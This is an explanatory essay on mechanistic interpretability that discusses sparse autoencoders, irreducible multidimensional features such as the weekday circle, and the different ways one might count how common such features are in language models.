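# Using dictionaries with multidimensional units to measure how common irreducible features are

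## Features, sparse autoencoders and what "irreducible" means

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs by breaking its internal state into parts that people can understand. One of its main tools is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites the first network's internal state as a sum of a few directions. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one recognisable thing, such as a famous bridge or a closing bracket, but some of what networks represent does not seem to fit on one direction. The best-known example is the day of the week, which several language models represent as seven points in calendar order around a circle, and a circle needs a plane. There is no agreed figure for how common such features are. One way to estimate it is to train dictionaries whose units are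 planes or other low-dimensional regions and compare them with ordinary SAEs.

### Activations and directions

A language model splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. In Mistral 7B, a small open-weight language model, the vector has 4,096 entries, so an activation is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Many image models compute the same kind of vector for each patch of a picture.

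A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, for example that the text is a question or that it is about dogs. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, treat a feature as a function that assigns a number to every text, so it doesn't depend on any particular model. Whether a given network represents that number is then a fact about the network, even if no one has a tool that can find it. Anyone who asks how common some kind of feature is has to assume this.

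The *linear representation hypothesis* holds that networks represent features as directions in activation space. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, wrote it as a sum:

x = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ + … + fₙaₙ

Here x is the activation, a₁ is the direction for feature 1, and f₁ is the strength with which feature 1 is present. The idea predates its name and appeared in work on word embeddings, which give each word a fixed vector. Researchers noticed that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen", as if gender were a vector one could add or subtract. The pattern is less consistent than this example suggests. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) notes that one popular set of embeddings scored 75% on an early test of such analogies and under 30% on a larger one.

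The survey also separates a strong version of the hypothesis, that networks represent *all* their features as directions, from a weak version, that they represent *some* this way. The weekday circle contradicts only the strong version. The weak version would hold whether nine in ten features were circles or the weekday circle were the only one, and neither version specifies a proportion.

There is also some confusion about what a circle would refute. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah, who had worked on the 2022 paper, wrote that its definition had conflated two claims. One is that each feature is one-dimensional. The other is that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense: their contributions add up when several are present, and each contribution scales with the feature's intensity. Olah thought additivity and scaling mattered far more, because researchers would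 have to rethink most of their methods if they failed, whereas multidimensional features would require only modest changes. A weekday circle is compatible with additivity and scaling. It lies in its own plane, and the network adds a point in that plane to everything else in the activation. The circle does challenge the assumption, built into SAEs, that each feature is one-dimensional.

### Superposition

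If features are directions, a layer with 4,096 dimensions can hold at most 4,096 of them at right angles to each other. A network can store more features than that by using directions that are only nearly at right angles, which is called *superposition*. The features then interfere with each other, so when one is present, others seem to be slightly present too.

Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in very small networks. One network compressed twenty features into five dimensions and then reconstructed them. When most features were present in most inputs, the network kept the five most important and dropped the rest. As the researchers made the features rarer, it began to store extra ones, at first in pairs pointing in exactly opposite directions and then in more elaborate arrangements. Rarity makes this possible because two features that seldom occur together seldom interfere, and a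 nonlinear step can filter out a little noise.

Suppose a network has m features, at most k of which are active at once. Garg and colleagues proved that a number of dimensions proportional to k² log m is enough for a linear probe to read every feature back to a fixed accuracy, and that the number can't be much smaller. The number of features a layer can hold therefore grows exponentially with its width, as long as few are active at a time. This means a network's width gives no useful indication of how many features it has, and anyone who wants to count them has to recover them first.

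### The sparse autoencoder

Superposition also suggests how to recover features. If every activation is a sum of a few directions from a long list, we can try to learn the list by requiring that each activation be rebuilt from only a few entries. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) did this for two small language models. The usual equations below are from *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), with slightly simplified notation.

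Encoder: z = ReLU(E(x − b₀) + b₁)

Decoder: x̂ = Dz + b₀

Loss: ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The encoder multiplies the activation x by a matrix E, adds constants, and applies ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The result z is a list of numbers, mostly zeros and often many times longer than x. Each entry of z is a *latent*. The decoder rebuilds the activation as x̂ by adding the columns of a matrix D, each multiplied by the value of its latent. These columns are the *atoms*, and together they form the dictionary. Since latent values are never negative, each latent's contribution to the reconstruction lies on one fixed ray.

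Training adjusts E, D and the constants to minimize a loss with two terms. The first is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latent values multiplied by a number λ that the researcher picks. When λ is zero, nothing limits the number of active latents, so the SAE can reconstruct almost any activation, but a reader then has hundreds of active latents to interpret for a single token. A large λ leaves a handful of active latents and a less accurate reconstruction. The number of non-zero latents for one activation is called L0, or scalar sparsity, and researchers usually compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against it.

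As a side effect, the L1 penalty shrinks every latent value towards zero, including those that should be large. Gao and colleagues avoid this with a variant called TopK, which keeps the k largest latents and sets the others to zero. The researcher sets the sparsity directly by choosing k, so the loss needs no L1 penalty. They trained a TopK SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations. When they replaced those activations with the SAE's reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute, so even a very large SAE loses a good deal of information.

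They also warn that an infinitely wide SAE with a single active latent could reconstruct every activation perfectly, by having an atom for every possible point, and explain nothing. So when dictionaries are compared, a better score on accuracy and sparsity isn't by itself evidence that one has found the network's features. For that reason, researchers also score interpretability. In Cunningham and colleagues' procedure, a language model reads passages where a latent is active, writes a description, and tries to use it to predict where else the latent will be active. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. A latent for words beginning with "w" scored 0.55, while its neighbour in the dictionary, described as "actions performed by a subject or object", scored −0.11.

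### Reducible and irreducible features

Any two directions span a plane, so it is easy to find two-dimensional subspaces in a network. It is harder to say whether a plane holds one two-dimensional feature or two one-dimensional ones. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024) provides the definition needed to tell them apart.

They let a feature f take values that are vectors with several coordinates instead of single numbers, and they look at how those values are distributed over the inputs on which the feature is active. One may rotate the coordinates and shift the origin, and then cut the coordinates into two parts, u and v:

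Rf + s = (u, v)

R is the rotation and s is the shift. The feature is *reducible* if some choice of R, s and cut gives the distribution p(u, v) either of two forms.

- It is *separable* if p(u, v) = p(u)p(v). The two parts are statistically independent: someone who knows u has learned nothing about v.
- It is a *mixture* if p(u, v) = w·p(u)δ(v) + (1 − w)·q(u, v), where w lies between 0 and 1, δ(v) puts all its weight at v = 0, and the two pieces do not overlap. On a share w of the inputs v is simply absent, and the feature lives in fewer dimensions.

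A feature is *irreducible* if no rotation and shift produces either form.

Engels and colleagues give the latitude and longitude of places as an example of a separable feature. The two numbers occur together whenever a text names a town, but they describe different things, and a network could represent them as two separate features without loss. The example is idealised, since the latitudes and longitudes of real towns are not independent. Their example of a mixture is dog breed, with one coordinate per breed. A text about a poodle has a nonzero value on the poodle coordinate and zero on all the others, so what looks like one multidimensional feature is a collection of one-dimensional features that never occur together.

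Points spread evenly around a circle are neither separable into independent coordinates nor a mixture. If u is the horizontal coordinate and v the vertical one, v must be zero when u is at its maximum, and v must be at its maximum or minimum when u is zero. The coordinates therefore depend on each other, and rotation doesn't change this because a rotated circle is the same circle. The distribution isn't a mixture because a straight line crosses a circle in at most two points, and the probability of landing on exactly those points is zero.

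That argument needs a continuous circle, but the week has only seven days. If the network uses exactly seven points and the days are equally frequent, a line through two of them contains two sevenths of the inputs, and the mixture formula, read literally, applies. Real activations form clouds rather than exact points, so the strict definition can seldom be used to classify a feature cleanly. Engels and colleagues therefore use graded scores, a separability index and a mixture index, and treat irreducibility as a matter of degree.

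They use this definition to restate superposition, writing the activation as a sum x = A₁f₁ + A₂f₂ + …, where each fᵢ is an irreducible feature with one or more coordinates and each Aᵢ is a small matrix that places it in its own subspace, nearly at right angles to the others. They prove that a layer still has room for exponentially many such features, although the number they can guarantee falls as the features' dimension grows.

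### How the circles turned up

Engels and colleagues started from ordinary SAEs so that they could find irreducible features without deciding beforehand what to look for. Two latents that span a circle's plane would have to be active together to rebuild a point on the circle, and the sparsity penalty discourages this. A large SAE tends instead to cover the circle with many latents that each respond to a small piece of it, which is called tiling. The atoms for neighbouring pieces point in similar directions, so the researchers grouped atoms by the angle between them. For each group, they ran text through the model, rebuilt the activations from that group's latents alone, and looked at the shape of the resulting cloud of points.

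"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" describes sorting about 25,000 latents from layer 7 of GPT-2 small, OpenAI's 2019 language model, into 1,000 clusters and inspecting roughly 500 of them by eye. Three clusters contained circles with their items in order: the days of the week, the months of the year, and the years of the twentieth century. The circle usually appeared in the second and third principal components (the directions of second and third greatest spread), because the first measured intensity. The whole shape is therefore closer to a cone. For layer 8 of Mistral 7B, the researchers used a simpler method to group 65,536 latents into about 2,700 clusters, and inspected some 2,000. They found the days and the months again, but nothing else that was clearly irreducible.

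Some models appear to use these circles to calculate. Engels and colleagues asked models questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Mistral 7B got 31 of 49 right, and Llama 3 8B got 29. The researchers then overwrote the model's position on the circle with the position for a different day and replaced everything outside that plane with its average value. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation did. GPT-2 has the same circles but answered only 8 of the 49 correctly, so a model can have a circle without being able to do arithmetic with it.

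*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) offers a good explanation of where such circles come from. How often two months appear near each other in text depends only on the interval between them. In a table of co-occurrences with that symmetry, the main patterns of variation are sines and cosines in pairs of equal strength, and each pair traces a circle. Simple word embeddings learn exactly these patterns, and the predicted shapes match what the researchers measured in large language models. We should therefore expect the statistics of text to produce calendar circles, and to produce similar curves for other concepts whose values are evenly spaced.

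The most serious challenge to the weekday example comes from *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026), which tested whether the circle is continuous. Olah had suggested in 2024 that continuity would be evidence for a true multidimensional feature, as when "midnight on Tuesday" falls between Tuesday and Wednesday, and Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" does shift towards Sunday in Mistral 7B. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, *Spokes, not a Ring* found that clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the ring, where neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and that an irrelevant phrase such as "very rainy" moved it about as far. Pushing the activation along the ring towards the next day barely changed the hour that the model predicted. When the researchers moved it steadily around the ring in an early layer, the model's behaviour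 stayed nearly the same around each day and jumped in between. They conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle. This result is compatible with calendar order and the two-dimensional layout but not with continuity, at least in the early layers, and continuity was what kept the circle from fitting the mixture formula.

### Why three circles are not a count

The share of clusters that contain circles does not measure how common irreducible features are. Three circles in 500 clusters is 0.6%, and two in 2,000 is 0.1%, but a cluster is not a feature, and the ratio depends on how many clusters the researchers choose. Engels and colleagues used 1,000 for GPT-2, and 5,000 would have given a different ratio. They also found the circles by looking for recognisable shapes in two-dimensional projections, which is a poor way to find a feature with four dimensions or one whose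 meaning nobody guesses. When they ranked all 1,000 GPT-2 clusters by their graded scores, days came 9th, years 15th and months 28th. The 25 other clusters that scored at least as well as months may be irreducible features that no one can interpret, or false positives. Engels and colleagues say they do not know why they found so few: they may have failed to interpret some, the rest may have more than two dimensions, the clustering may be too weak, or there may not be many.

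Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, show curved arrangements in Llama-3.1-8B for age, temperature and colour as well as days, and describe such structures as ubiquitous. They picked those concepts because each varies smoothly, wrote sentences that ran through the values, and plotted the result. This is a sound way to show that a curve exists, but more examples chosen this way do not help estimate what share of all features are curved, because they are not a random sample of what the model represents.

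The proposed test starts by training an ordinary SAE and a dictionary of *blocks*, small sets of atoms that switch on and off together, on the same activations. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) did much the same for an image model in *Structuring Sparsity*. The test then compares how accurately, sparsely and intelligibly each dictionary describes the activations. If the blocks do better with equal resources, the next step is to check every block for irreducibility. The share of features that pass is the estimate of how common irreducible features are.

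## What a prevalence figure would count

The question "how common are irreducible features?" has at least five reasonable answers for a single network, and they can differ by a factor of ten or more. For example, suppose a layer has 1,000 features, of which 950 are single directions and 50 are irreducible and two-dimensional, and suppose we know which are which.

### Five ways to count

Counting by feature gives 5%. This count is the most natural reading of the question, but it is the hardest to carry out because nobody has a list of a real network's features.

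Counting learned units gives a very different figure. Suppose an SAE uses one latent for each of the 950 one-dimensional features and tiles each of the 50 two-dimensional features with 30 latents. It then has 950 + 50 × 30 = 2,450 latents, of which 1,500 (61%) tile a multidimensional feature. Someone who inspected latents at random would conclude that most of what the layer represents is multidimensional.

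The figure of 30 depends on the SAE and on the shape of the feature. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on single artificial shapes. The SAEs could use thousands of latents on some hollow spheres, but when the intensity of the feature also varied, they stopped improving at about two latents per dimension. At that rate each two-dimensional feature takes four latents, and the share falls to 200 in 1,150, or 17%. Some evidence from real networks supports the lower rate. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, grouped similar atoms in published SAEs and found a median of 1.67 atoms per dimension for Mistral 7B and 2.18 for GPT-2, although a group of similar atoms need not correspond to a feature. At the other extreme, Michaud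 and colleagues simulated an SAE with 100 million latents on data where only one feature was multidimensional. It found 3 million features, so about 97 million latents went to the multidimensional one. That feature accounts for 97% of the latents but is only one of the 3 million features found.

Counting blocks instead of latents reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) trained dictionaries of three-dimensional blocks on artificial activations with 128 known features. Some curved features split across two blocks, and some blocks held as many as three unrelated straight features. If every two-dimensional feature in the invented layer split in two, those features would account for 100 of 1,050 blocks, or 9.5%. If the one-dimensional features merged in threes instead, the two-dimensional features would account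 for 50 of about 367 blocks, or 14%, and the merged blocks would look multidimensional too.

A count by token depends on how often each feature is active. Suppose each one-dimensional feature is active on 1% of tokens and each two-dimensional feature on 5%. An average token then has 9.5 active one-dimensional features and 2.5 active two-dimensional ones, so 21% of active features are multidimensional. If features occur independently, 92% of tokens have at least one active two-dimensional feature. If the two-dimensional features were active on only 0.1% of tokens, they would make up 0.5% of active features and appear on 5% of tokens. The tester also has to decide what counts as one active feature. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) counts an active block once, however many of its coordinates are non-zero, on the grounds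 that coordinates that could switch on separately would be separate features. Counting non-zero coordinates instead would raise the 21% to 34%.

The share of variance is also 34% if every active coordinate contributes equally, and higher if the two-dimensional features are stronger. In a real network this count is only approximate, because features in superposition overlap slightly and because the variance that a dictionary fails to reconstruct belongs to no feature. It matters all the same, because it is close to what dictionary training optimizes. Michaud and colleagues write the expected loss of an SAE as

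p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + …

where pᵢ is how often feature i is active and Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the loss that remains on it when the SAE gives it nᵢ latents. A feature that is active on one token in a million hardly affects this sum. A comparison of reconstruction errors is therefore weighted towards common, strong features, and it can't by itself give a share by feature.

The last way to count blocks is by their effect on the model's output, which depends on the task. Dalili and Mahdavi gave Mistral 7B prompts such as "The class meets on Monday. The class meets on" and removed the part of the activation in one block's subspace. The total probability of weekday names fell from 90% to 45%. The same block presumably makes no difference to most text, so a share measured this way applies only to a stated set of prompts. These shares also need not add up to 100%. Engels and colleagues point out that a model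 may carry the same information in other subspaces as a backup, in which case removing one copy could change little.

A tester should choose one of these counts before training anything, since anyone who chooses afterwards can report 5% or 92% for the same network. The share by feature is the best choice for a claim about what networks represent, but it should only include features above a minimum frequency. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) assumes that all features are single directions and proves, under some regularity conditions, that a dictionary with m atoms recovers the features whose frequency sufficiently exceeds the combined frequency of everything beyond the m most common. The paper calls this frequency "prevalence", which here means the share of features that are multidimensional. Small dictionaries thus give a sample of common features. In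 the invented layer, where the two-dimensional features are the most common, a dictionary that recovered only the top 200 features would put their share at 25%. A usable figure would be something like "5% of features active on at least one token in 10,000", reported with the share by token.

### The dimension of a shape and of its subspace

A prevalence figure also depends on whether "multidimensional" refers to a feature's shape or to the subspace containing it. The dimension of a shape is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it, which for a circle is one, the angle. The dimension of its subspace is the number of linear directions needed to contain it, which for a circle is at least two. If the feature's strength also varies, so that the circle becomes a cone, the shape has two dimensions and the subspace has three.

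Engels and colleagues define irreducibility by the subspace a feature occupies. A tester who used the dimension of the shape instead would class the weekday circle as one-dimensional and leave it out of the count, even though it spans a two-dimensional subspace.

The dimension of a shape doesn't determine the dimension of the smallest subspace that contains it. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) describes a deformed sphere that has d dimensions as a shape but fits in no subspace with fewer than 2d. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) examines how a language model tracks the number of characters on the current line of text. The average activations for each of 150 counts lie along a curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variance. Ten SAE latents cover the curve, and two of them are active for most counts. The same feature therefore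 has one dimension as a shape and six as a subspace, and takes up ten latents. In an image model, Fel and colleagues found that the code for the orientation of curves spreads a single angle over several planes.

Fel and colleagues still expect these subspaces to be small in trained networks, because this reduces interference between features that are active together. But this limits their size only loosely, since 100 active features in a layer with 4,096 dimensions could each have 40 dimensions without overlap.

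The number of dimensions found for the character count, six, also depends on the 95% cut-off. A gently bent line might have 96% of its variance along one direction, so it would be one-dimensional at 95% and two-dimensional at 99%. The definition of a prevalence figure therefore has to include the cut-off, particularly if many features are slightly curved.

### What the rival hypotheses predict

The two hypotheses are that nearly all features are single directions and that a substantial share are irreducible and multidimensional. The invented layer fits the first if we count by feature and the second if we count by token, so the hypotheses conflict only once the tester has chosen which to count by and what share is "substantial".

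The two hypotheses are also closer than they look. Engels and colleagues note that their multidimensional version of superposition is a stricter form of the one-dimensional version, because any two-dimensional feature can be written as a sum of two one-dimensional ones. The stricter form adds the requirement that the parts depend on each other. An experiment that can't detect this dependence can't distinguish the hypotheses, and several obvious measurements can't detect it.

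| Measurement | Nearly all features are single directions | A substantial share are irreducible and multidimensional | Separates them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction with equal numbers of active units | Wider blocks do better | Wider blocks do better | No |
| Reconstruction with equal numbers of non-zero values | Blocks do much worse | Blocks do slightly worse or equally well | Only by the size of the gap |
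| Description length | Blocks need more bits, unless features often occur together | Blocks need fewer bits | Only after allowing for co-occurrence |
| Block rank above one | Expected | Expected | No |
| Block rank as blocks get wider | Keeps rising | Levels off | Partly |
| Latents that recur across SAEs | Many | Many, if the matching is loose | Not with loose matching |
| SAE latents inside a block's subspace, across training runs | Same directions each time | Often different directions | Yes, with exceptions |

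Wider blocks reconstruct better whatever the features are like (first row), because each active block supplies several numbers where a latent supplies one. Fel and colleagues found this steady improvement in the image model DINOv3 and concluded that reconstruction can't be used to rank the dictionaries.

Comparing the dictionaries at equal numbers of non-zero values is fairer, but an SAE can in principle copy any block by holding each of its atoms twice, once with each sign. The SAE therefore never has to do worse, and only the size of its lead is informative. With 24 non-zero values, a block-sparse dictionary with blocks of width three can activate eight blocks. If every feature is a single direction, the SAE can represent 24 features, and the blocks can match it only by merging features. If every feature is three-dimensional, both can represent eight. If 5% of features were multidimensional,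 the SAE's lead would be almost the same as if none were, so this measurement could detect multidimensional features only if they made up a large share of the total.

Description length, the number of bits needed to transmit an activation, can favor a block even when the block is reducible. One label covers all of a block's coordinates, which saves bits when features occur together, but features that are single directions can also occur together. In an SAE with 131,072 latents, Peng and colleagues found 114,762 pairs in which one latent is a special case of another, such as "Potatoes" under "Food". A block that held both would save a label, yet the pair is a mixture, and so reducible, because many texts about food don't mention potatoes.

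Of the shared predictions, rank is the easiest to mistake for evidence of multidimensional features, because a block can use several dimensions to represent a feature that has only one. Dalili and Mahdavi tested this on artificial activations whose features had known dimensions from one to eight, using blocks of width ten. The blocks that matched one-dimensional features had an average effective rank (here, the number of directions that make up 90% of the block's learned map) of 7.1. A penalty on rank lowered this to 4.2 and left the blocks for eight-dimensional features at 7.9. That ordering is right, but a rank of four would still be weak evidence that a feature is four-dimensional. They measured rank from the block's weights. Stable rank computed from the block's values on real inputs may be less inflated, and a figure that levels off as blocks get wider would be better evidence than any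 single value above one.

Researchers have interpreted the stability of SAE features in opposite ways. Peng and colleagues derive stability from single directions. They trained SAEs on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, and found that about 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 latents. Between SAEs trained on different datasets, 26% to 59% of directions matched. For principal components, the figure was at most 15%. Bhalla and colleagues instead attribute the instability of SAE features to curved features, which many different tilings can cover equally well.

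The first result is less decisive than it looks, because a circular feature could pass as four stable directions. Peng and colleagues count two directions as a match if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7, which allows an angle of about 45 degrees. If two SAEs each cover a circle with four evenly spaced latents, every latent has a partner within 45 degrees however the two sets are rotated, so all four match. Peng and colleagues also tried a stricter rule, which drops a match if either direction has another candidate, and 25% to 57% of directions still matched across datasets. A circle with eight or more evenly spaced latents would fail this rule, so the result rules out fine tiling as the main explanation, but not circles with four latents.

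A sharper test would combine the two dictionaries by finding a block whose subspace recurs in every training run and then checking the SAE latents inside it. The latents should point in the same directions in every run if the subspace holds separate one-dimensional features, but their directions should vary if it holds an evenly filled circle, which has no preferred directions. The test could misclassify a circle with dense spots. For example, if the weekday circle is really seven tight clusters, SAE latents may point in the same seven directions every time, and the test would count the circle as seven one-dimensional features.

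## How a standard sparse autoencoder represents a multidimensional feature

An SAE can represent a circle in two ways. It can span the circle's plane with a few atoms that are active together, so that their latent values act as coordinates. Or it can tile the circle with many atoms that are each active on a short arc. Both can reconstruct the circle accurately, so the reconstruction error doesn't show which one a trained SAE uses. The difference affects the comparison with blocks, because a two-dimensional block would add little to an SAE that spans the plane but could replace dozens of latents in one that tiles the circle.

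A standard sparse autoencoder needs at least three atoms to span a plane. Two would be enough if their values could be negative, but ordinary latents can't go below zero, so two atoms reach only the wedge between their directions. Three atoms at 120 degrees to each other work because every point in the plane lies between two of them. Four atoms, one for each end of two perpendicular axes, also work.

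### When the geometry forces tiling

Dalili and Mahdavi prove a lower bound on the number of atoms. Suppose a feature fills a patch of a sphere of radius t in a d-dimensional subspace, and at most k atoms may be active for it at once, where k is less than d. To reconstruct every point to within a small error ε, the dictionary needs at least

N ≥ C(t/ε)^((d−k)/k)

atoms. The constant C depends on d, k and the size of the patch, but not on the error.

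The proof compares areas. Any k atoms span a k-dimensional subspace, and the points of the sphere within ε of that subspace form a band whose area is at most a constant times (ε/t)^(d−k). N atoms form at most kN^k sets of k or fewer, and the bands of these sets must together cover the patch. So N^k must be at least a constant times (t/ε)^(d−k), and taking the k-th root gives the bound.

Suppose the feature is a circle of radius 1 and only one atom may be active at a time. A line through the centre is within 0.1 of every point whose direction differs from its own by up to 5.7 degrees, since the sine of 5.7 degrees is 0.1. Each atom therefore covers 11.5 degrees of the circle, plus another 11.5 degrees on the opposite side if its latent may be negative. Covering the whole circle to 10% error takes about 16 atoms if latents may be negative and 32 if they may not. With negative latents allowed,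 1% error takes about 158 atoms, roughly ten times as many, as expected from the exponent of 1. If two atoms may be active together and their latents may be negative, two atoms can reconstruct the circle with no error.

The number of atoms needed rises steeply with dimension. If a feature fills six dimensions and only one atom may be active, cutting the error to a tenth multiplies the bound on the number of atoms by 100,000. With three active atoms the factor is 10, and with five it is 1.6. Dalili and Mahdavi illustrated the one-atom case with time expressions in GPT-2, which take up about ten dimensions. They reconstructed each expression from the best single atom out of N, and the largest error fell slowly as N grew. In ten dimensions, halving the error should take about 512 times as many atoms.

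This applies to real SAEs only if the feature fills a patch of its subspace, which a thin curve doesn't. If one atom is active at a time, the number of atoms needed to cover a curve is roughly proportional to the curve's length divided by the error, however many dimensions it bends through. A feature made of seven separate points likewise needs only seven atoms. The character-count curve in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* spans six dimensions, yet ten latents cover it with about two active at a time.

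The other condition is that k is the number of atoms available to *one* feature. An SAE with 64 active latents and ten active features has about six latents for each feature, which is more than enough to span a plane. In Dalili and Mahdavi's artificial data, cutting the total number of active latents from 64 to 32 raised the atom count for 16-dimensional features from about 32 to 647 but left it near 8 for four-dimensional ones. Geometry therefore seldom forces an SAE to tile a circle, though it can do so for a high-dimensional feature.

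### Why an L1 penalty favours extra atoms

An SAE may tile a circle even so, because tiling can lower the training loss. Dalili and Mahdavi show this for the L1 penalty, using a loss that halves the squared error:

½‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

For example, a point at distance 1 from the origin and at 45 degrees to two perpendicular atoms has a coordinate of 0.707 along each. With λ = 0.1, the penalty shrinks each latent value by λ, to 0.607, which leaves an error of 0.1 along each axis. The error term is then ½(0.01 + 0.01) = 0.010 and the penalty is 0.1 × 1.214 = 0.121, for a total loss of 0.131. A third atom in the point's direction lowers the loss, even though the first two already span the plane. Its latent is 0.9 and the other two are zero, so the error term is 0.005 and the penalty is 0.090, for a total of 0.095.

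This is because the L1 penalty adds up the distances moved along each direction. Reaching the point along two axes gives a total of 1.41, while going there directly gives 1.

Dalili and Mahdavi generalize this to a feature spread evenly over a sphere in two or more dimensions. If λ is small enough, adding *any* new direction within the subspace lowers the average loss. They also consider a dictionary that contains the basis plus spare copies of its atoms. Turning one spare copy slightly towards the diagonal always lowers the loss, so leaving the copies where they are does not minimize it.

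The L1 penalty favors tiling a circle with more latents, but the gain from going beyond a dozen or so is tiny. With λ still at 0.1, the loss averaged over the whole circle is about 0.118 for two evenly spaced signed atoms, 0.100 for four and 0.096 for eight. It can't fall below 0.095, because the latent values always add up to at least the length of the reconstruction. Going from two atoms to four therefore achieves about four fifths of the possible reduction, and each further doubling achieves much less.

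The proof assumes that each activation gets the best possible latent values for the dictionary, but a trained encoder may not be able to produce them because it is a single matrix followed by a simple nonlinear step. The proof also doesn't cover TopK SAEs, as Dalili and Mahdavi point out. TopK allows at most k latents to be active and doesn't penalize their size, so a diagonal atom has no direct benefit when two latents are available for the circle. It could still help indirectly, because a point that needs one latent instead of two leaves a latent free for another feature. This would matter when k is small, but neither of Dalili and Mahdavi's results establishes how strong the effect is.

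### Whether tiling crowds out rarer features

A latent that helps tile a common feature can't be used for a rarer one. Michaud and colleagues modelled this by treating training as allocating latents, with each additional latent going to the feature where it most reduces the expected loss. If every feature is either on or off, one latent can fully represent it. The SAE then learns as many features as it has latents, starting with the most frequent.

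A feature that rewards tiling changes this. Suppose the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^−(1+α), and the loss on each feature falls as n^−β when it has n latents. A small β means that the loss keeps falling slowly as latents accumulate. The outcome depends on which exponent is larger:

- If β is greater than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to the number of latents N.
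- If β is less than α, it grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)), and the number of features per latent falls towards zero.

For example, when α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, an SAE with ten times as many latents represents only five times as many features. The simulated SAE that used about 97 million of its 100 million latents for one feature was in this second regime.

Michaud and colleagues say they can't tell which regime real SAEs are in, because nobody knows either exponent. To estimate α, they looked at how often latents fire in Gemma Scope, a published collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 language models. Firing rates fell with rank at slopes of −0.57 and −0.74, which they take to mean that α is between about 0.5 and 0.7. This looks like a mistake, because their own formula gives a slope of −(1+α), so slopes this shallow would make α negative, which is on the harmless side of the threshold. If tiling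 distorts firing rates, they are also a poor guide to how often the underlying features occur. More speculatively, Michaud and colleagues suggest that α might match the exponents that describe how language models improve with size, which are 0.07 and 0.34 in two well-known studies.

Estimates of β depend on the shape of the feature. On hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions, Michaud and colleagues measured a β of about 0.05, which is below all the positive estimates of α. But when they let the distance from the centre vary between 0.5 and 2, a plateau appeared at two latents per dimension, which suggests that those SAEs used one latent for each end of each axis. They call this probably the strongest argument against the crowding-out problem, and the circles found in GPT-2 also vary in intensity.

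The encoder probably explains the difference. A ReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary. A boundary that cuts off a 30-degree arc of a circle of radius 1 cuts off about 122 degrees at radius 2 and misses the circle entirely at radius 0.5. So a ReLU latent can't pick out a narrow range of directions at every intensity, and therefore can't achieve the saving described in the L1 proof.

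This limitation affects TopK SAEs less. A TopK SAE keeps only the latents with the largest values, and if the encoder's constants are small, doubling an activation doesn't change their ranking. Michaud and colleagues tested only ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs (the latter set any value below a learned threshold to zero), so their reassuring result may not hold for TopK SAEs. Plots by Bhalla and colleagues also suggest that TopK SAEs are less limited in this way. Around the weekday circle in Llama-3.1-8B, the latents of TopK SAEs divide the space by angle, while those of L1 SAEs divide it along flat boundaries.

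Heavy tiling should also be detectable, because atoms crowded onto one shape point in similar directions. Michaud and colleagues compared each atom in several Gemma Scope SAEs with its nearest neighbour and found no large group of near-duplicates. In some SAEs, between 10 and 100 atoms had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97. In the one SAE where they followed these up, the neighbour never fired in 250 million tokens, so the pairs were not tiling a shape together. Many more atoms had very close neighbours in an older image model, Inception-v1, but these could be duplicates, which an L1 penalty does little to discourage.

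The Gemma result is evidence against dozens of latents lying on a single circle. It is much weaker evidence against moderate tiling, since twelve atoms evenly spaced around a circle have a similarity of only 0.87 to their neighbours. It also would not reveal the worst case in the model, a common feature with many dimensions. Ten thousand atoms scattered over a sphere in eight dimensions would typically be about 20 degrees from their nearest neighbours, a similarity of 0.94, and would look unremarkable.

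### Capture, tiling and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues looked for both solutions in trained SAEs. They say an SAE *captures* a curved feature if a fixed group of atoms, no larger than the dimension of the feature's subspace, reconstructs every point on the feature to within a set error. They divide tiling into two kinds. In *shattering*, nearly separate sets of latents handle different regions, as when each latent covers one arc. In *dilution*, several latents are active in each region and neighbouring regions share many of them, but no compact group accounts for the whole feature.

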